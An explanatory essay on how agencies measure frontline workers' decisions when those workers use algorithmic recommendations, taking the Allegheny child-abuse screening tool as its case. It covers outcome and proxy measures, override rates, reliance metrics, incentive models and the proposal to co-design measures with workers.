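# Co-designing measures of decision quality with frontline workers, and how poor measures distort reliance on algorithms

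## Background: frontline decisions, algorithmic recommendations and measures

Frontline workers, the employees who decide individual cases for a public agency or a hospital, now often use an algorithm's score or recommendation when making decisions. Call screeners at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked this way since August 2016. Suppose a caller reports only that a 15-year-old is missing school, but the family has many records in the county's databases and the screening software labels the report high risk. The screener has to weigh the mild allegation against the high-risk label and recommend that the county either investigate the family or close the report.

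Her employer also monitors how she and her colleagues decide. If managers count how often screeners override the software, she has a reason to follow it that has nothing to do with the child. If they grade her by what later happens to the children in the reports she closed, she is safest closing very few. So how an agency measures decisions can change them. One proposed remedy is co-design, which here means that the agency draws up its measures with the workers it will judge by them, and that those workers share in the choices.

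### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The software in the example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, is a decision support tool, which means it gives a worker a score or recommendation on a case and the worker makes the decision. It is relevant to only part of the hotline's work, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use come under a separate statute, and staff may close them without an investigation. These discretionary reports made up about 82 percent of referrals in the period after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

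A screener first records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else who belongs to the household. She then runs the tool, which pulls the administrative records of everyone she has listed and returns a score from 1 to 20. The developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 items of data to draw on (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on observations of the hotline's staff at work, lists earlier referrals, juvenile probation and behavioural health records among the inputs. Many earlier referrals raise the score, and an infant or toddler raises it more than a teenager does. All the model receives about the current allegation is its type, which the screener picks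 from a fixed list, so the score leaves out any other details of it that she heard on the phone.

Developers train these algorithms to predict a particular outcome, called the target. The first version of the Allegheny tool had two targets, whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later dropped the target of repeat reports, reasoning that it allowed a high score to reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. The tool now predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report.

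What the screener sees next depends on the score and on the children's ages. The county's account of April 2024 gives these rules:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" in place of a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Close |
| Any other combination | | The number | None |

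The screener makes a recommendation and passes the file to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The supervisor may agree with the screener, the score or neither, and may send the file back if it has too little information for a decision. To close a report in the high-risk protocol, the supervisor has to override the default. An override is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation, and at the time of the 2022 study supervisors also had to write out their reasons for it. Investigators and later caseworkers do not see the score, so it directly influences only the screening decisions at the hotline, where staff make more than 80 a day.

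WESA (2023) reported the US Justice Department's interest in the tool and a complaint that a Pittsburgh lawyer had filed for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The tool appears to be still in use in 2026, since the county describes it in the present tense on an undated web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. That page gives no score bands and does not mention overrides, so the 2024 account seems to be the latest detailed statement of the rule. The thresholds may have changed since then, as they have before. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, staff described an automatic screen-in for high-risk reports involving children under three, and the age limit in the 2024 rule is 16.

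### What the score stands for, and what workers do with it

The county's 2024 account says the score estimates the chance of court-ordered removal, while its web page says it estimates the chance that a child will experience harm. Harm often happens out of sight, and no database records all of it, so the developers used removal, which leaves a court record, as a proxy (a measurable substitute). But a child can suffer harm without a judge hearing of it, and removal depends on what the agency and the court do as well as on what happens in the home. When the tool labels the truant 15-year-old high risk, the label means that cases involving families with similar records have often ended in removal. It does not establish whether this teenager is in danger tonight, which many of the screeners thought it was their job to judge.

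A worker's reliance on the algorithm is how far her decisions follow it, whatever she thinks of it. If the teenager is safe and the screener recommends an investigation because of the label, she over-relies by following a wrong recommendation. If the records point to a real danger that never came up in the call and she dismisses the label, she under-relies. She cannot tell which situation she is in when she decides, and often nobody can tell afterwards either.

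Reliance also varies from case to case, which a single average would hide. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

Agencies still want to evaluate decisions with numbers. A measure is any rule that turns decisions into a number or a grade. The override rate, the share of recommendations that workers override, is among the easiest to compute. The county cites early research on its own hotline in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. This figure doesn't show whether they overrode too many, because the overridden cases could all involve families whom the county rightly left alone or children whom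 it should have protected. To find out, someone has to judge whether the individual decisions were good.

### Why a good decision can end badly

The outcome of a single case is an obvious measure of the decision behind it, but a poor one. In a hypothetical example, 200 reports look alike to anyone who reads everything in the file, and experienced reviewers agree that the county should close every one. Two of the 200 children later come to serious harm. Judging by outcomes would fault two screeners and credit the other 198, although all of them made the same decision on the same information for the same reasons. It would most likely also credit a colleague who closed such a report without opening the file.

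The outcome of one case thus depends on both the worker's judgement and facts she could not have known. Over many cases the luck partly evens out, and if one screener's closed reports end badly far more often than those of colleagues with a similar mix of families, a supervisor has good reason to ask why. Each outcome therefore gives a little information about decision quality, but serious harm is rare enough that a pattern may take a long time to appear.

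Reviewers can also judge a decision on what the worker knew and did at the time. A recent dispute in the same county, about older adults rather than the screening tool, is an example. WTOP News' *Elder abuse agencies reject cases experts say they should investigate* (2026) describes a call to the state's elder-abuse hotline about a 65-year-old woman living alone in a house with part of its roof missing and a risk of electrical fire. The intake worker recommended an immediate investigation. Within hours, a county worker decided that the woman did not need protection, without interviewing her, visiting the house or gathering more information. Four former protective services specialists read the file at reporters' request and concluded that the county had made the wrong decision. Their objection would hold even if the woman had come to no harm, because the county worker had a grave allegation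 and made no attempt to check it.

Pennsylvania's Department of Aging once turned this kind of review into a measure. Every day, its specialists reread the reports that counties had rejected and overturned the rejections they disagreed with. The share of rejections they disagreed with fell from 14 percent in 2019 to about 5.4 percent a few years later. County workers may have made better decisions, or they may have learned what the reviewers wanted, and we can't tell which from the trend alone. The department has since scaled the reviews back, and its spokesperson called the old process "arbitrary". A measure based on review avoids the luck in outcomes, but it depends on the reviewers' judgement.

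Decision quality is how good a decision was, judged by its reasoning, its use of the available information, its results, or some mix of these. The right mix is disputed, including in Allegheny County. The county justifies its tool partly on the grounds that, before it was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to mean the model's own ranking, which is based on the chance of removal within two years. A screener who was trying to decide whether a child was safe that week was doing a different task. Kawakami and colleagues warn that such comparisons can grade workers on a task they are not performing. The county could reply that long-term risk should be part of the task and that the tool exists to make screeners consider it. Which side is right depends on what the hotline is for, and more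 data on removals will not settle that question.

### The proposal to design measures with workers

The idea of giving workers a say in this argument comes from the same 2022 study. Its researchers visited the hotline twice over two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside the staff like apprentices and asked them to think aloud as they weighed a report. The screeners took 32 calls under observation but made recommendations with the tool after only seven of them; two supervisors made another 14 decisions with it. All 13 participants were then interviewed, most for about 45 minutes. The county gave the researchers access, and they did the analysis and writing independently of it.

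This design is good for finding out how people reason and what they believe their managers want. With one office, 13 people and 21 observed decisions made with the tool, it provides only weak evidence of how common any behaviour or belief is. Some staff said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement because an analytics team was tracking overrides.

Kawakami and colleagues close with nine recommendations, which they limit to agencies with good reason to expect that a tool will do more good than harm. They ask agencies to give workers feedback on both the process and the outcome of decisions, and to "find ways to co-design measures of decision quality with the workers themselves". Co-design goes further than consultation because workers would help decide what counts as a good decision. The county had already consulted workers to some extent. In 2018, the developers added allegation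 types to the model because workers wanted them included.

The study gives three reasons to design measures with workers. First, workers may be more motivated to use a measure, and to improve their decisions with it, if it captures something they find meaningful. A screener who cares whether a child is safe tonight will probably learn little from a grade based on court orders two years later. Second, workers may also be more likely to notice a measure's shortcomings because they know what the database leaves out, such as that two parents are reporting each other throughout a custody fight or that a father on file is in jail. Third, they may be well placed to see when a measure creates counterproductive incentives, because they are subject to them. For example, a manager may take a falling override rate as growing agreement with the tool, but a screener knows whether she agreed with it or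 just gave in.

The interviews lend some support to the claims about shortcomings and incentives, because these workers had already noticed problems of both kinds without anyone asking them to design a measure. The claim about motivation has less support, because Kawakami and colleagues proposed co-design but did not test it. No one in the study designed a new measure or worked under one, so the study could not compare screeners who had designed their own measure with screeners who had been given one by management.

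## What can be measured about a decision, and what each measure misses

An agency that wants to grade its screeners can look at what happened after each decision, or compare the decision with a recorded outcome used as a proxy for the correct answer. It can count how often a worker agreed with the algorithm. It can also ask experienced colleagues to reread the file, check whether the worker took the proper steps, or measure how long the decision took. The software usually logs agreement and time already, so those two measures take almost no extra effort to collect. The others require follow-up records or senior staff's time. The choice matters because different measures can rank the same workers in opposite orders.

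### Later outcomes

To judge decisions by their results, an agency has to link each decision to records from the following months or years, such as new reports, hospital visits or court orders. Results matter most to the public, and they work well for judging a whole programme. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial could establish this without anyone knowing whether a particular adviser was right about a particular student. Results are harder to use for grading individual workers, partly because luck affects them.

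An agency often learns the outcome for only one of the possible decisions. Statisticians call this selective labels, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how a candidate performs only if it hires her (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they investigate. Suppose one screener closes 50 reports and a colleague sends 50 similar ones for investigation. Some of the colleague's cases may end in a placement, which seems to show she was right to worry. The closed cases are unlikely to produce evidence for or against the first screener's decisions. A literature review in *From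 Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same gap in medical testing, policing, hiring and content moderation.

An analyst can try to estimate the missing outcomes from similar families whom the agency treated differently. But the families have to be alike in everything that influenced the decision, and a screener may have reacted to something the database doesn't record, such as a child crying in the background. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a method for this case, but it gives only partial answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that the record explains which outcomes are missing.

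The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 children whose families have similar records. If it closed every report without investigating, 40 of the children would be reported again within six months. Instead, the county investigates them all, the families receive services that help, and only 15 children are reported again. An analyst who takes 15 percent as the risk for such families will conclude that they are fairly safe and that the screeners were too cautious, when the figure is low because the screeners' decisions led to those services.

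Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write the problem down formally. Let Y be the outcome, here whether someone reports the child again within six months. Let X be what the records contain about the family, and let T be the decision, with T = 1 if the county investigates and T = 0 if it closes the report. The screener needs to know E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for such a family if the county closes the report. A model trained on all past records estimates E[Y | X], which mixes closed reports with investigated ones. A model trained only on closed reports estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. That equals the quantity she needs on two main conditions:

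- Among families with the same records, the county's choice to close or investigate had nothing to do with how they would have fared after a closure.
- The county closed at least some reports from every kind of family for which it wants a prediction.

The crying child breaks the first condition, because the screener investigated that family for a reason that also bears on its risk.

The same thing happens in the paper's two other settings. A care-management programme may change the cost of a patient's later treatment, and a training course may change a jobseeker's later earnings. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs for all three settings and checked whether the code estimated what the outcome would be without the intervention. When the request gave only general background, the six older models' code did this in 0 of 169 responses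 for child welfare, 0 of 180 for healthcare and 36 of 180 for job training. Code from the five models that were new in September 2026 did it in 34 of 150 responses for child welfare, 3 of 150 for healthcare and 117 of 150 for job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because those data are well known in research on cause and effect.

When the request explained in ordinary language how the decision affects the outcome and when staff would use the prediction, 1,345 of the newer models' 1,350 responses contained suitable code. Without that explanation, 57 percent of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the text but didn't deal with it in the code. These percentages may not carry over to a real agency, because the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, a language model did most of the scoring, and nobody ran the code. The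 results still show how easily a plausible-looking analysis can count a successful intervention as evidence that none was needed.

Outcomes also make some kinds of error easier to see than others. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, there is a victim, an arrest and perhaps a newspaper story. If she detains someone who would have come back to court without incident, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. At a child-abuse hotline, wrongly closed reports may come to light when a child is badly hurt, though many will not. A needless investigation ends with a finding of no abuse, but that doesn't prove the screener was wrong to ask for it, and the family's distress is rarely recorded. A tally of known errors is therefore likely to contain far more of one kind than the other, and nobody can say how skewed it is because errors that leave no trace can't be counted.

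### Accuracy against a proxy

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. To compute it, an analyst needs a recorded answer for every case to treat as correct. She can then score thousands of decisions in seconds and compare workers with one another or with the algorithm. Accuracy is also the most popular measure among researchers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use algorithmic advice, and 16 reported accuracy.

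In many experiments, the organisers know the right answer because they chose tasks that have one. An agency usually has only a proxy. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the proxy from the construct, which is what the worker is trying to judge but nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's medical need or an applicant's future job performance. Courts use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, and employers use managers' reviews as a proxy for job performance. When the proxy differs systematically from the construct, a worker can judge the construct correctly and still score badly.

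Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. Its cost predictions appeared to fit Black and white patients equally well. But spending reflected need differently for the two groups, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. If a nurse had seen how ill one of these Black patients was and overridden a low score to enrol him in extra care, a hospital that graded her decision against costs might well have marked it wrong.

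More accurate prediction would not have helped, because the algorithm already predicted the wrong outcome well. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from other researchers in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. For the Allegheny tool, one concern is that even a perfect forecast of removals would not show a screener which children are in danger now.

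### Agreement with the algorithm

Agreement is much easier to measure because the agency can calculate it from the software log without knowing the right answer. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the algorithm's recommendation. For yes-or-no recommendations, the override rate is the remaining share.

How well agreement with an algorithm measures decision quality depends on the algorithm. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. A nurse's high rate of agreement with it would have been poor evidence of good nursing.

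Agreement doesn't even show that the algorithm influenced the decision. A screener may follow the recommendation because it changed her mind or because she had already reached the same view. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first judgement matched the advice. To tell these apart, the agency has to ask for the worker's own judgement before showing her the recommendation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. In Allegheny County the screener runs the tool before she makes her recommendation, so the county would need to add a step to record her judgement first.

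Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced measures that use this first judgement. In a yes-or-no case where the worker and the algorithm disagree at first, one of them must be right, so there are four possible results. Call the number of cases of each kind a, b, c and d:

- a: the worker was wrong and switched to the right recommendation.
- b: the worker was wrong and kept her own answer.
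- c: the worker was right and kept her own answer.
- d: the worker was right and switched to the wrong recommendation.

All the common measures can be calculated from these counts. The right-hand column shows how many experiments used each measure, according to Raees and Papangelis.

| Measure | Formula | Experiments, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions matching the algorithm ÷ all decisions | 8 |
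| Switch fraction | (a + d) ÷ (a + b + c + d) | 7 or 8 |
| Over-reliance | d ÷ (a + b + c + d) | 13 |
| Under-reliance | b ÷ (a + b + c + d) | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | a ÷ (a + b) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | c ÷ (c + d) | 9 |

The count for the switch fraction is uncertain because the review's text and table differ by one. Relative AI reliance is how often a worker who was initially wrong accepted a correct recommendation. Relative self-reliance is how often a worker who was initially right rejected an incorrect one. A good decision-maker scores high on both, while someone who always accepts the recommendation scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.

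Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Raees and Papangelis also describe an older usage in which over-reliance means accepting any wrong recommendation, even if the worker had already made the same mistake on her own. The formula in the table excludes cases where she had already made that mistake, because she and the algorithm never disagreed. Two studies that report "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

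### Three workers and 100 cases

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three workers use the same algorithm to decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The algorithm is right in 80 of them. Worker A accepts every recommendation. Worker B overrides 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones. Worker C overrides 24 of the right recommendations and accepts all 20 wrong ones.

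| Worker | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| B | 16 | 8 | 24% | 88% |
| C | 0 | 24 | 24% | 56% |

B improves on the algorithm and C makes it much worse, but a manager who looks only at override rates can't tell them apart. A worker with 24 overrides could have any accuracy from 56 percent, which is C's result, to 96 percent, if they catch all 20 wrong recommendations and reject only four correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with an algorithm that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow it in two-thirds of cases can have any accuracy from 33.3 to 100 percent.

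A simple comparison of rates can mislead too. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance. Under one, reliance is excessive if a worker accepts recommendations more often than the algorithm is right. A fails this test because she accepts every recommendation from an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time. C passes because she accepts only 76 percent, even though she accepts all of the wrong recommendations and 70 percent of the right ones. She fails another test, which compares how often a worker accepts wrong recommendations with how often she accepts right ones.

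B and C rely on the algorithm equally often, so the whole 32-point difference in their accuracy comes from how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) generalizes this idea. It compares a real decision-maker with an ideal one who relies on the algorithm just as often but judges perfectly in each case whether she or the algorithm is more likely to be right. The difference between their scores is the loss from poor discrimination between good and bad recommendations. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's score and the best attainable score is the loss from relying too much or too little. The distinction matters to an agency because telling C to override less would not teach her which recommendations to override.

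Suppose the agency had also asked B for her own answer first, and she disagreed with the algorithm 40 times. She was right in 18 of those cases and kept her answer in 16, so her relative self-reliance is 16 ÷ 18, or 89 percent. She was wrong in the other 22 and switched in 14, so her relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 22, or 64 percent. B rarely gives up a right answer, but she keeps wrong ones too often. On her own she would have been right in 76 cases, so she and the algorithm do better together than either does alone. B also accepted four wrong recommendations, and neither relative measure includes the two where she had made the same mistake herself.

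Real decision-makers also differ in how well they override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, describes one study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time and another in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. In a third study, on sentencing, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. An override rate doesn't show whether a worker overrides more often for some groups than for others.

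Even a measure that takes correctness into account can improve when people haven't become measurably better at spotting errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance, which broadly means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the advice was presented. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of trials without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against interpreting the rise in appropriate reliance as an improvement in spotting errors.

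Most of this evidence comes from people who don't do the job. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated algorithm. An earlier survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found tasks ranging from predicting reoffending to guessing the number of jellybeans in a picture, and warned that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. The formulas work for any yes-or-no decision, but an agency may learn little about its own staff from the typical values that researchers find with them.

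### When "right" means matching a flawed proxy

The example so far assumes that someone knows the right answer in all 100 cases. Suppose instead that "right" only means matching the recorded proxy, and that the proxy is wrong in 20 cases. The effect depends on which 20 cases they are.

| Worker | Accuracy by the proxy | True accuracy, proxy errors spread evenly | True accuracy, proxy errors all in cases that only C overrode |
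|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 73% | 68% |
| C | 56% | 54% | 76% |

If the errors are spread evenly over each worker's right and wrong decisions, the differences between the workers shrink but their order stays the same, so the agency is still right to think B the best and C the worst. In the last column, the errors are in 20 of the 24 cases where C alone rejected a recommendation that the proxy counted as right. C is then the best of the three and A, who never questioned the algorithm, is the worst, even though the log and the accuracy scores are the same as before.

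The last column is an extreme case, but there is reason to expect something like it when an agency grades its workers against the same outcome that the developers trained the algorithm to predict, because the algorithm and the grade then leave out the same things. A worker who overrides the algorithm because of something the proxy leaves out will look wrong exactly when she has contributed something the algorithm missed. Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance have the same problem, since calculating them also requires knowing who was right.

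An agency can look for signs of a poor proxy by checking decisions against more than one record. Guerdan and colleagues list several that child-welfare agencies may hold, including confirmed allegations, new reports, foster placements and hospital stays. If C's overrides look bad when judged by placements but good when judged by hospital stays, the agency has a reason to doubt placements as a proxy before it doubts C. It still won't know which record is closer to the truth, and C may be a poor judge, so someone has to read her cases.

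### Review, process and speed

Experienced peers can review decisions, as they once did daily at Pennsylvania's Department of Aging, if they have a full record of what the worker knew at the time and enough hours to read it. They can consider details that no outcome record contains, and they can judge a closed report as easily as an investigated one, so selective labels are not an obstacle. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining rates of correction with reviews of individual cases, because a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. The paper doesn't test this combination, but the comparison of B and C supports its argument.

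Reviewers see only what the worker wrote down, which may not include the tone of a caller's voice. If they know that a child later died, the warning signs may seem more obvious than they were at the time, so an agency would do well to hide the outcome from them. Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Guerdan and colleagues note that labels based on human judgement can vary a good deal with the rater and the instructions. An agency can have two people review each file and check how often they agree.

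Agreement among reviewers is only partly reassuring, because people with the same training may share a blind spot. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) deals with a similar problem in data from a child-maltreatment hotline. Guerdan and colleagues describe its method as treating the experts' decision as correct where experts are consistent and using the recorded outcome elsewhere. The method performed best in every kind of simulation except one, which was a failure mode the researchers had identified. It rests on the assumption that consistent experts are right, and an agency that grades decisions by peer review must make much the same assumption.

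Process measures cover only whether the worker did what a careful person would do, such as opening the earlier records, checking the caller's account against them and writing down her reasons. The agency can find this out from software logs, notes and a checklist. These steps are within the worker's control, so bad luck doesn't lower her score, and the agency can give her feedback the same day. The Pennsylvania county worker who rejected the elder-abuse report without an interview or a visit would have failed such a check at once. But a worker can open every record and still misunderstand them. A checklist also reflects somebody's idea of which steps matter, and a worker who follows it exactly may miss what makes a case unusual.

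An agency can measure speed from timestamps alone, as cases per hour, minutes per decision or the share of reports that staff handle before a deadline. Speed belongs in some definitions of a good decision because delay can do harm, such as when a child is in immediate danger or a family can't pay the rent until someone approves its benefits. But speed doesn't show whether the decision was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when people have to approve every decision under pressure to get through many cases, their oversight degrades into rubber-stamping.

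The same timestamp can also support opposite conclusions. A manager with a long queue may want staff to spend fewer minutes on each case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* lists staff review time among the things to check when an organisation claims that people really oversee its algorithm, and in that check a very low figure is a bad sign. A screener who takes two minutes may have skipped the file, or she may have twenty years' experience and a simple case.

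## How a measure changes the choice to follow or override

A screener may have a sensible reason for skipping the file. Reading it takes time, and if the algorithm is usually right, she may gain very little from the extra work under her employer's measure. Some researchers model this as a choice that weighs effort against reward. Their models leave out a lot about real people, but they help to separate several ways a measure can distort a decision, each of which needs a different remedy.

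### When checking isn't worth the effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model and an experiment based on it. A worker sees the algorithm's recommendation and can either accept it or work the case out herself. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- γ is her reward for a correct decision.
- β is her penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the cost to her of the effort of working the case out.
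- P_AI is the probability that the recommendation is right.
- P_H is the probability that she would be right if she worked the case out.

The reward and the penalty can be non-financial. For a salaried screener, the reward might be a good appraisal and the penalty an awkward conversation with her supervisor.

If she accepts the recommendation, she can expect to earn P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. If she works the case out, she can expect P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

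P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

If working out a case took no effort, she would accept only when the algorithm was at least as likely to be right as she was. The last term lowers that threshold. Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, which lowers the threshold by 0.1. A worker who would be right 80 percent of the time then accepts advice that is right 72 percent of the time, because accepting earns her 0.44 on average and working out the case earns 0.40. Over 100 such cases she makes 28 mistakes instead of 20, even though in the model she knows both probabilities.

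A measure can change any of the costs and rewards. If a manager counts cases per hour, each minute on a file counts more against the worker, and λ rises. If the worker's appraisal barely depends on whether she was right, γ and β are small and the same effort matters more by comparison. When γ and β are both halved to 0.5, she will accept advice that is right only 60 percent of the time.

Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but it may not be one if the screener spends the time she saves on another family's report. The agency should value that time too, and it may want her to accept the advice. The conflict arises when a mistake harms the agency or the family much more than it harms her. If the agency's stakes were ten times hers, it would want her to accept only advice that was right at least 79 percent of the time.

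To correct the distortion, the paper proposes a bonus, θ, for each correct answer that the worker reaches on her own. She then accepts the algorithm's advice when P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β), and the distortion disappears when θ = λ ÷ P_H, which is 0.25 in the example. A bonus of 0.5 would be too large. It would raise the threshold for accepting advice to 90 percent, so the worker would reject advice that was right 85 percent of the time in favour of her own judgement, which is right 80 percent of the time. To set the bonus correctly, an employer has to know how much effort a case takes and how likely the worker is to get it right. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to observe and vary with the person and the task.

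### When overriding has a price

The model accounts for the effort of thinking but not for any burden of disagreeing with the algorithm. Many workplaces add such a burden, such as a form to fill in or a manager who counts disagreements. The following extension, which is not in Holstein and colleagues' paper, includes this burden.

Suppose a worker has already worked out a yes-or-no case and disagrees with the recommendation. She has already made the effort, so λ no longer affects her choice. Let p be her confidence that she is right after taking the recommendation into account, which leaves a probability of 1 − p that the algorithm is right. Let k be the cost to her of an override. Overriding earns her p × γ − (1 − p) × β − k on average, and following earns her (1 − p) × γ − p × β. She overrides only if:

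p > 0.5 + k ÷ (2 × (γ + β))

With the reward and penalty still at 1 and k at 0.4, she overrides only if she is more than 60 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If she is 55 percent sure, she follows it even though she thinks it is probably wrong. If k reaches 2, she follows it even when she is certain that it is wrong.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a more general model that gives the same threshold when both kinds of error are equally harmful. In its main version, the worker is penalized only for overrides that turn out to be mistakes, as a doctor might be for harming a patient after departing from a recommended procedure. In the example, a penalty of 1 for each mistaken override also produces a threshold of 0.60. But a worker who is certain she is right expects no penalty and still overrides. This is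 a reason to examine the overrides that went badly rather than make every override laborious. However, the agency would then need to learn how overrides turned out, and it would sometimes blame a worker for bad luck.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, when the charge for overriding goes up, the worker follows the algorithm at least as often and her decisions are no better on average. They can get worse, because overriding is how she brings her private knowledge into the decision. In some settings the agency would do better to give her no recommendation. The proof assumes that she and the agency agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree, for example because a screener cares too little about needless investigations, pressure to follow the algorithm might improve her decisions. So if overrides fall after an agency discourages them, that alone doesn't show that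 decisions got worse.

The penalty for overriding the algorithm may also be larger in one direction than the other. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face an outcry or a malpractice suit. Similarly, a screener probably has more to fear from closing a report the algorithm labelled high risk than from investigating one it labelled low risk. If so, a measure that penalises overrides will mostly increase the number of investigations.

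A screener may agree with an algorithm's recommendation because reading the file takes too much effort, or because she has read it and is afraid of what will happen if she overrides. The software log shows agreement in both cases, but the remedies differ. More time and easier access to old records would help only in the first case. In the second, her notes may show that she disagreed if they list good reasons against the decision she made. The two problems can also compound each other, since she has little reason to read a file if she expects to follow the recommendation whatever it contains.

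### When the grade and the algorithm share a proxy

The calculations so far assume that the employer rewards decisions that are actually correct, but an agency usually has only a proxy to go by. If it grades screeners on the proxy that the algorithm predicts, P_AI and P_H become the chances of matching that record. An invented example shows the effect:

| | Screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right about whether the child is in danger now | 80% | 65% |
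| Matches the record of removal within two years | 70% | 80% |

If the agency could grade the screener on present danger, with the same reward, penalty and effort as before, she would accept only advice that was right at least 70 percent of the time, so she would work the case out herself. When she is graded on removals, she accepts any advice that matches the record at least 60 percent of the time, which the algorithm's advice easily does. She would follow it even if working the case out took no effort and overriding carried no penalty.

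Raising the reward and penalty reduces the first two distortions, because γ + β is in the denominator of both fractions, but it strengthens this one. Each time the screener uses her own judgement, her grade falls by an average of 0.10 × (γ + β). That is 0.2 when the reward and penalty are both 1, and 2 when they are both 10. A screener who cares about the child might accept the smaller loss but give up her own judgement to avoid the larger one.

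A shared proxy doesn't always favour the algorithm. A screener who knows that the father on file is in jail may predict the removal better than the algorithm does.

### Work that no measure covers

A measure of decisions can also draw workers' effort away from the rest of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks where the employer may be able to measure only some of them. Workers who earn more for the measured tasks may shift effort to those and neglect the others. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

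Suppose a screener has 30 minutes for each report. She spends 20 working out the right recommendation and 10 writing notes for the investigator who will visit the family. The county then starts grading her recommendations but not her notes, so she spends 28 minutes on the recommendation and 2 on the notes. Her grade goes up, but the investigator arrives without knowing about the family's dog or a violent uncle. Her recommendations may be better, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the problem. The notes get worse because both tasks use the same 30 minutes. If writing careful notes also helped her decide, she would have less reason to cut them.

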